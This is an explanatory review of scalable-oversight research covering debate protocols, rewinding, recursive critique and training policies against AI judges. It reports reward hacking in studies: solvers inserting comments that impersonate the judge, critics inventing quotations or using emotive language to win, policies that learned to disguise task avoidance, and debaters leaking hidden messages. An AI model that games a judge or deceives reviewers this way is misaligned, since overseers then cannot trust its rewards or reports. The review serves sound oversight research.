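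In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, the challenger instead estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the claimant has to identify which estimate is wrong. For the 600-digit number, the challenger could give each half a 50% chance of containing no factor. Without the factor's location, the claimant cannot identify which estimate is too low.

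Holland and colleagues report that, under certain stability assumptions, this protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent. Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the estimates for its parts cannot overturn the conclusion. The argument about factors seems far from stable, because it depends on roughly $10^{300}$ candidates all failing to divide the number, and a tiny change in the estimate for each could reverse the conclusion. A case that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence is more likely to be stable.

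### Rewinding the model

Every form of debate above relies on one honest debater, but developers need oversight most when they do not know whether they can trust any of their models. In July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi published protocols with a single prover that could be dishonest. A developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, and then restore the saved state so that the model has no memory of being asked. Guan and colleagues have since used this technique, which is not possible with a person, to make such protocols more efficient.

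Both approaches require the computation to be *robust*. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust on a given input if changing up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers would not change the output. Suppose a developer has written a procedure that combines a lawyer's answers to 10,000 narrow questions into a verdict on a contract, and that the verdict would survive changes to 10% of the answers. The protocol then works roughly as follows:

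1. The model carries out the procedure and produces a complete record, including the answer it says the lawyer would give to each question. It stores the record in an error-correcting code, which spreads the information so that different records differ in many places. The developer saves the model's state.
2. The verifier asks for a few symbols of the stored record and restores the saved state before each request. The model cannot adjust an answer to fit what the verifier asked earlier, so it might as well have fixed the whole record in advance.
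3. The verifier uses these symbols to test whether the verdict follows from the recorded answers.
4. The verifier picks some of the 10,000 questions at random and puts them to the real lawyer. If any answer differs from the record, the verifier rejects the verdict.

If the verdict is wrong but follows from the recorded answers, more than 10% of those answers must be false. A random sample of $t$ answers misses all of them with probability at most

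$$(1 - \varepsilon)^t$$

which is about 15% for 18 answers. Once the errors from the other steps are included, a false verdict passes one run with probability at most 1/3. Thirteen runs would therefore take 234 answers from the lawyer and bring the probability below one in a million. The lawyer would have no more to do if the procedure involved ten million questions.

The model's work is roughly proportional to the size of the original computation. The verifier has to process a description of the whole procedure once, but can reuse the result for every later contract. The protocol also avoids cryptography, whose security usually rests on unproven assumptions. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would undermine some such assumptions.

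| Protocol | What the judge has to trust | Requirement for the claim | Honest AI's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One of the two debaters | Solvable with polynomial memory | Unlimited |
| Doubly-efficient debate | One of the two debaters | Result of a computation that an AI system can run | Polynomial |
| Prover-estimator debate | One of the two debaters | A stable argument | Comparable to its opponent's |
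| Rewinding | The developer's control over the model's memory | A robust computation | Proportional to the original computation |

Control over memory is a demanding requirement for AI agents. If a model can write to a file or website that the developer does not restore, it can leave itself notes about earlier questions, and Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee then fails. The developer would have to run the check without tools or outside connections, or restore everything the model can reach.

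Requiring robustness also excludes some important questions. Whether a contract contains a hidden price increase can depend on one clause on page 2,900. Changing a single answer would then change the verdict, so a random sample would have to cover nearly every clause to be reliable. Debate handles this case easily if the challenger knows about the clause, because the challenger can point the judge straight to it. Rewinding is better suited to verdicts that depend on a broad pattern of evidence.

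Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its predictions were a particular digit. In the largest test, with about 67 million sets, the verifier queried the classifier about 80 times and took 12% as long as the full computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long as the full computation. However, Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority by itself from a similar number of predictions. They also chose images for which the answer was robust. The experiment therefore measures how much time and how many classifier queries the protocol needs, but does not show that the protocol can supervise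 work that could not be supervised before.

### Correct verdicts and selective evidence

These theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict, not what else the judge comes to believe from reading the arguments. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, which an honest debater could win with evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, although nobody had asked about the cause. If several sets of true evidence would win the debate, the debater can choose the one that leaves the impression it wants.

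They prove a narrower result about the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the claimant states probabilities. Suppose the claimant knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question, and raises each probability it states by a small amount $\Delta$ if the answer is yes or lowers it by $\Delta$ if the answer is no. If $\Delta$ is less than a quarter of the difference that the judge tolerates, the claimant's chance of winning hardly changes. But the debate reveals information about the hidden answer. Over $T$ steps, the amount revealed grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until it is a substantial share of what there is to know.

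With a tolerance of 1/600, $\Delta$ has to stay below 1/2,400, so it would take millions of steps to reveal much. A human judge would be unlikely to notice such small changes, let alone be persuaded by them. The theorem also measures what someone could work out from the record of the debate, and Holland and colleagues did not test what judges believe afterwards. The theorem is better evidence that debaters could pass hidden messages than that they could mislead a judge about a bridge.

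As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also propose letting the challenger object to the average error over the last $W$ steps as well as to a single error. Small errors in the same direction add up, so a longer window exposes smaller ones. By their formula, the window has to be at least 256 steps long before the guarantee covers any of the changes that were previously safe for the claimant, and the judge has to check every step in it. A claimant could probably still avoid detection by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a prearranged pattern, which would keep the average error near zero.

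With ordinary selective evidence, the challenger can at least tell the judge what the claimant left out. But the rules reward the challenger only for winning, so it has no reason to point out an omission that does not affect the verdict.

### When people make mistakes in checking

A judge in these protocols is supposed to carry out each check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human error. In its protocol, a person questions one AI system about a fixed claim and checks its answers. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

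Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every mistake lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with probability at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

If the same limits apply to each of $n$ checks, a false claim passes them all with probability at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$, and a true claim does so with probability at least $(ac)^n$, where $a$ is the lowest probability that an honest AI system gives an adequate answer. Each extra check lowers both bounds, so a review needs enough checks to stop false claims but few enough to let true ones through. Sometimes no number of checks can guarantee both.

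In one of their examples, an organiser looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking requirements picked at random from a list of 100, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. A schedule with one conflict passes a correct check 99% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of the checks correctly, a schedule must pass 332 checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad one to 5%. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes that many checks is only $0.9^{332}$, which is practically zero. An organiser with time for 332 checks would do better to go through the whole list three times.

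Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. To test whether $C$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, a person can choose a random column $v$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. If $C$ is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, the check takes 10,000 multiplications, whereas computing the product directly takes a million.

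Zhang and colleagues suppose that a person computes such a product correctly 93.8% of the time, so a wrong answer could get through 6.2% of the time. If the person instead does five random checks, getting each one right about 99% of the time, they accept at most 3.3% of wrong answers and at least 91% of correct ones. These reliabilities are assumed, not measured. The direct calculation also meets the paper's targets if its assumed mental load is halved.

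They also ran simulations in which a second language model took the person's place and chose its own questions instead of following prescribed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The theorems do not apply to these conversations, because nobody knew how likely any of Haiku's questions was to expose a mistake.

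### Judging critiques instead of answers

Nobody knows how to write such checks for most fuzzy tasks. People might still be able to judge a critique of an answer that they could not have written themselves. DeepSeek's meta-verifier depends on a similar idea. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging that judgement is easier still.

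Thirty-two graduates answered multiple-choice questions, with 64 questions per subject. Some participants answered directly. Others read two of those answers, with the reasoning behind them, and wrote a critique that ended with their own choice. Participants at the next level read the two answers and two critiques before doing the same, and each further level added two more critiques. Accuracy rose with each level, while the time per question generally stayed about the same or fell.

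| What participants wrote | Mathematics | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.3% | 49.1% |
| Critique of two answers | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| Critique of two critiques | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| Critique at the third level | 93.8% | 67.2% |

Participants at later levels had more of other people's work to draw on, so some improvement was likely anyway. Wen and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, a vote among direct answers was right 81.8% of the time, a vote among critiques 86.6%, and a critique of critiques 90.6%. In English, a vote among critiques did almost as well as a critique of critiques, at 60.8% and 60.9%. The advantage over voting among critiques was at most about three questions out of 64 in each of the five subjects tested.

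In a second experiment, Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and the earlier critiques, and people made only the final judgement. On hard mathematics questions, people were right 43.8% of the time on their own. They were right 68.8% of the time after reading two answers from the larger model, whose own answers were right 63.3% of the time. Adding two AI critiques raised this to 70.3%, but adding another level of critiques lowered it to 65.6%. Accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four combinations of model and subject. Each fall was a difference of one to three questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra level helps or hurts.

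Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The ones it always gets wrong matter most for oversight, because all of its answers and critiques on them may contain the same mistake. The third experiment, which used only AI models, suggests this could be a serious problem. The models mostly struggled to improve on their first answers through critiques. When one of them, Qwen2.5 14B, was shown two wrong answers, its critique reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% when one of the two was right. These are small models by current standards, and more capable ones may be better critics.

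Nobody in the human experiment was trying to mislead the next participant. A dishonest critic could write the equivalent of an obfuscated argument, and the person judging it would have the same difficulty as the challenger with the 600-digit number.

### Facts and human judgements

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only claims that are definitely true or false. For example, a schedule either has a conflict or does not, whatever the organiser thinks. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements, because a person cannot wrongly accept a claim that is neither true nor false.

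The theorems about debate and rewinding can include human judgements, but only by treating the oracle's answers as correct. They can establish that a verdict matches what people would have concluded if someone had asked them every small question and combined the answers in the specified way. In the case of the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries, a debate could accurately establish the probability that a randomly chosen expert would approve of a response, but not whether to train on that mixture of standards.

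A robust computation gives the same verdict as it would with perfect answers, provided the people behind the oracle answer no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions wrongly. Random slips may well stay below that limit, but a misleading presentation that affects everyone in the same way could easily exceed it. The protocol would then confirm a verdict that better-informed people would reject.

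Someone also has to break the original judgement into small questions that people can answer, and none of these theorems explains how to do this for a contract or a research plan. Some judges in Ought's film-review experiment made mistakes because they saw only short quotations, and the protocol would have confirmed those mistakes if these judges had been the oracle.

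## What happens when a model is trained against an AI judge

An AI judge's accuracy depends on which answers it has to judge. Developers usually measure it on a fixed set of answers, but training keeps shifting the policy's answers toward ones the judge scores higher. Accuracy can therefore fall a lot even if the judge itself stays the same.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer. At the start, 60% are correct, 39.9% contain ordinary mistakes, and 0.1% are wrong in a way that happens to convince the judge. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the ordinary mistakes and 95% of the convincing wrong ones. As a rough model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

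| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Average reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.52 | 84% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.80 | 79% |
| 30 | 78% | 0.83 | 63% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.93 | 13% |

At first, training does what the developer wants, because the judge rejects most ordinary mistakes and they soon disappear. Convincing mistakes are still rare after ten rounds, but the judge accepts them a little more often than correct answers, and this advantage compounds until they make up 90% of all answers. The reward keeps rising, so a developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

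In this model, training reinforces convincing mistakes only because the judge scores them higher than correct answers. Real training can go wrong more easily, because on a hard question the policy may be unable to produce a correct answer, and a convincing mistake may be the only output that earns a reward.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's mistakes a policy will exploit first. A mistake matters in training only if the policy produces the relevant kind of answer and the judge accepts it. They therefore calculate a pattern's *exposure*, the number of undeserved rewards it can expect per training step:

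$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of answers that follow the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts those answers. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one, so the policy should learn it later, if at all.

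Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven different judges. They tracked 14 answer patterns that contain no real mathematics but that some judges accept. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs. A judge's high accuracy in an ordinary test did not prevent exploitation. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

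These patterns were so rare in the model's natural output that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training data. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which weakness a policy finds first, but not of how often it would find one if none had been planted.

The policy exploited judges only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem with one another. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, the method reinforces each accepted answer with a strength of

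$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Suppose a policy samples eight answers to a problem, the judge accepts or rejects each one, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A worthless answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if the judge accepts only that one, but about 0.35 if it accepts seven of the eight, including the worthless one. Tricks therefore earn the largest advantage on problems that the policy cannot yet solve. People may also be unable to judge answers to many of these problems.

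### Google DeepMind's experiment with a critic

A critic might protect the judge by pointing out mistakes it would otherwise miss. Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The tasks were mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Except in one comparison run, Google DeepMind hid the answer key from both models and used it only to measure the results.

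Each round of debate had four steps:

1. The policy, as the *solver*, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as the *critic* and writes a critique of the solution.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward $r$ is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1 - r$.

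If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training updates the model in both roles. The baseline had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution. In the comparison run, the answer key set the reward, which gave an estimate of the best result the judge-based methods could achieve.

Google DeepMind measured the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. This can reveal a failure that is not visible from accuracy alone. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75% of the time, but its correlation is 0.

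Without a critic, the judge's correlation fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, while its accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked and then declined. The solver had begun to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

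Such tricks may spread easily. The gap in reward between training problems and new problems was smaller with the AI judge than with the answer key. Google DeepMind suggests that one trick can fool the judge on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, the policy could learn a trick on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool, then use it on many others.

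With a critic, the solver's reward rose less and the judge's correlation lasted much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked higher and stayed close to that peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

With the judge alone as the baseline and the answer key as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is

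$$\text{PGR} = \frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap, but this was only about two percentage points. The figures come from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with the answer key. Google DeepMind calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

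Finding the peak of a run also requires an answer key. Without one, a developer has to guess when to stop, and stopping the baseline late produced a worse model. The most useful result is therefore that accuracy in the debate runs stayed high as training continued. Slower training may explain some of this stability. Google DeepMind reduced the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline with the same reduced learning rate would show how much the critic contributed. Slower training probably does not explain everything, because the solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through and still did not develop the baseline's tricks afterward.

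Google DeepMind also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With both the critic and the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critic. In preliminary runs, the reply made no difference for the standard judge, perhaps because its verdicts were already reliable.

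The improvement did not come from more honest arguments. With the weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with bold text, capitals and accusations. Even so, the exchange seemed to direct the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

In another test, researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. Google DeepMind calls this a relatively mild test. It does not show that debate would correct a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training.

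### Critics that exploit the judge

Google DeepMind had to restrict the critic to get these results. It limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. In preliminary runs without limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Google DeepMind thinks that debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

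150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake to a weak judge. The limits also did not make the critic honest. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

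A blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. The team wants to deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they accept that the critic may lie if this leads to better solutions. This is reasonable as long as the judge can detect the lies. If it cannot, the solver may learn to avoid the answers that are easiest to attack, even when they are correct.

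The judge may be the main obstacle to better results. When Google DeepMind rewarded the critic for matching the answer key, the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict. A critic can evidently classify a solution correctly and still fail to lead the judge to the right verdict.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critics misled the judge much more. The critics learned to denounce every solution in strong, emotive language. When they had two turns, they learned to call the solution correct in the first and condemn it in the second. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy still improved. This is possible because training compares solutions with one another. If the judge rejects nearly every solution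 but rejects correct ones slightly less often, correct solutions still receive a higher reward on average.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* identifies several differences between the studies' designs. Wells and colleagues used an easier dataset and a model that could already solve most of the problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) to leave room for improvement. Google DeepMind used more capable models and harder problems, so its model had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions. These differences may matter, but so may the word limits, since Google DeepMind's own critic came to dominate without them. Giving the critic the last word cannot explain the difference in results by itself, because the critic also had the last word in Google DeepMind's main experiment.

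It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this without a full training run. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and measured accuracy as selection increasingly favoured the solutions the judge scored highest. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further benefit.

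By contrast, Google DeepMind's preliminary runs with fixed critics were no better than the baseline. A fixed critic might be enough when selecting among existing samples but not during training, when a policy can discover a trick on one problem and use it on others. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 questions, and its measurements were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

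### When a critique improves the label

Most earlier studies of debate tested whether reading a debate helps a judge choose the right answer, and did not use debate for training. In the experiments that Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters could quote from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that debate could help in this situation, though not with every kind of debater. Results were more mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

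Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a 2024 study found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success.

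Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A stronger model wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the solver also defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

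They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached the right verdict in a debate had checked the solution for themselves.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
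| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critique. When gpt-oss-20B was given only the solver's defence, it checked the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts. This fell to 31% with a critic, so the critique seems to have replaced the judge's own checking without adding anything better.

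Where debate worked, it reduced the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. This combination is useful for training because approving an incorrect solution teaches the policy to repeat the mistake. The first critique provided nearly all the benefit, and removing the later exchanges changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. A critic helped more than a second copy of the solver's model defending a solution of its own, at least on programming problems.

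Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues describe the condition as a minimum level of judge ability in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which they rewrote in June 2026 to include mathematics. That could be a serious limitation, since debate would then fail with the judges that most need help.

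Weak judges may do better with a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones. A judge who relies on the advisers' agreement has little protection against a mistake they both make.

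Elasky and colleagues tested only the labels and did not train a policy on them. A single critique may be enough for a judge on ordinary solutions, but in Google DeepMind's experiment, the weaker judge did better with a further reply once the players had learned to exploit that judge.

### Testing human judges the same way

Human judges can have the same problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. A developer comparing human and AI judges should therefore train one policy against each judge and compare how often each judge approves its policy's wrong answers before and after training. Comparing the judges on a fixed set of answers would miss the weaknesses each policy learns to exploit.

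Experiments on debate with human judges have not gone this far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

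The rise to 57.6% is encouraging, but that is not much better than the 50% people would get by guessing. The low starting point was partly deliberate, because the experiment was designed so that about half the participants would start with a false belief about the general topic. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and took a weighted vote.

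AI judges started with much higher accuracy than people and benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one test, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not by a statistically significant amount. People may have improved more because they had more to learn about the subjects. The debaters did not train against any of these judges, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be harder to exploit than AI judges.

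### What mathematics, code and puzzles leave untested

Google DeepMind and Wells et al. used mathematics because an answer key let them detect when the judge was wrong. But a key that covers only final answers cannot show whether the reasoning is sound. It can also make the judge's task harder than in debate theory, where the judge settles the dispute by checking one step. Finding a false step in these experiments did not prove that the final answer was wrong, so the judge sometimes had to solve the problem itself.

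Fuzzy tasks have no answer key, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible objection from a sound one. Google DeepMind suggests studying these tasks with a more powerful AI judge in place of the key. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and their results show how this can go wrong.

One experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, as the source of truth on general requests such as writing tasks. Smaller judges were trained to imitate its scores, some with reasoning before scoring and some without. Both kinds agreed with the larger model to a fairly similar degree on a fixed test. Policies trained against the judges without reasoning followed the usual pattern: their rewards from the judges rose while their scores from the larger model fell. Policies trained against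 the reasoning judges got high scores from both those judges and the larger model.

This looked like a success until Liu and colleagues read the answers. The policies had learned a general way to avoid the task while making the avoidance look appropriate, which fooled both the larger model and the judge they had trained against. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, where a small model using it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. In a study of debate on fuzzy tasks, a stronger AI judge's scores could likewise show an improvement that was not real. People would have to read some of the answers to check, and on the hardest tasks they might not be able to tell.

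Long documents pose another problem. A critic limited to 150 words could warn a judge about a price increase on page 2,900 of a contract, but it might need far more space to show that 40 harmless-looking clauses together leave the client with all the risk. If the limit kept the critic from showing this, the policy could learn to spread unfair terms across many clauses. Results on mathematics problems with short solutions provide little evidence of how often this would happen.

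Critics may also influence which standard the policy learns. The psychiatrists, for example, disagreed about whether a response must state that it came from an AI system. A critic rewarded for defeating responses could object whenever the statement was missing. If the judge usually agreed, the policy would learn the stricter standard, even though nobody had decided it was right. Testing against an answer key cannot reveal this problem, because the key settles in advance what counts as correct.

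## Extending a small number of human judgements

A judge that was accurate at the start of training can become unreliable as the policy changes, so developers have reason to collect new human judgements. Experts may have time to judge only a few of the new outputs, or they may be able to judge only easier outputs than the ones the policy now produces. Either way, a model has to extend a small set of human judgements to many more cases. If experts lack only time, they can check some of those cases to see whether the model is getting them right, but they can't do this if the outputs are too hard for them to judge.

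### Asking experts for comments during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied experts whose only limitation is time. They trained models on two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. Stronger AI models stood in for the human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. The stand-in expert wrote a detailed critique of an output and then scored it out of 100.

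For comparison, the researchers first had the expert score everything. This took on the order of 100,000 scores, and the average score the expert gave rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then tried to recover as much of these gains as possible with far fewer expert assessments, by training the policy against a stand-in judge built from the same model as the policy.

With only the expert's grading instructions, the stand-in recovered 8% of the gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Within a few hundred steps the policy began to *over-optimise*, which means that its scores from the stand-in kept rising while its scores from the expert fell. The remedy was to collect new comments from the expert and update the stand-in. In the main version, the comments went into the stand-in's prompt:

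1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert comments on them and scores them.
2. A strong model compares the expert's assessments of ten outputs with the stand-in's and writes a marking guide. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the developer keeps the three guides whose scores agree best with the expert's.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps against the average score from those three guides.
4. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If the average score has fallen by more than one standard deviation, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, training continues from step 3.

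The check in step 4 has to be frequent because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

To choose between guides in step 2, they needed a measure of agreement that predicts the effect of training. Suppose each training step raises the probability of an output in proportion to $A$, the amount by which the stand-in scores it above the average for its prompt. If $R$ is the expert's score and $\eta$ is the size of the step, the expert's average score changes by roughly

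$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ R \cdot A \right]$$

Suppose the stand-in scores one story 10 points above average and another 10 points below. If the expert gives them 64 and 60, the average product of the stand-in's deviations and the expert's scores is $(640 - 600)/2 = 20$, and training should help. If the expert's scores are reversed, the average is −20, and training should do harm. So the stand-in can score outputs much too high overall and training should still help, provided it ranks the outputs for each prompt as the expert would.

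In practice, this formula overwhelmingly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling, perhaps because stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long. Measuring the agreement properly also took about 1,000 expert assessments, so most of the expert's effort in the prompting runs went into checking the stand-in rather than teaching.

Ye and Benton also tried fine-tuning the stand-in on the expert's assessments until it wrote similar ones. Fine-tuned stand-ins were harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

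| How the stand-in learns from the expert | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It does not | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
| Guides or examples in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more assessments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

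For research plans, prompting did no better than the stand-in with no comments. For stories it helped, but almost all the improvement came before the second round of comments. Fine-tuning worked much better on both tasks, but it needed thousands of assessments. With fewer, it made the story judge agree with the expert less than before.

Besides repairing the stand-in, the fresh comments helped when Ye and Benton trained new story policies from scratch. A judge that had seen comments only on the original model's stories could not recover the full gain. Judges from the second and third rounds could, presumably because they had learned about the kinds of story that training tends to produce.

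Training on scores without comments worked less well. Ye and Benton trained another story judge on the expert's scores alone, with as many assessments as the largest fine-tuning run used. Each update brought the judge back into agreement with the expert, but the policy was over-optimising again within 200 steps. By contrast, a judge that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that also learned from the scores.

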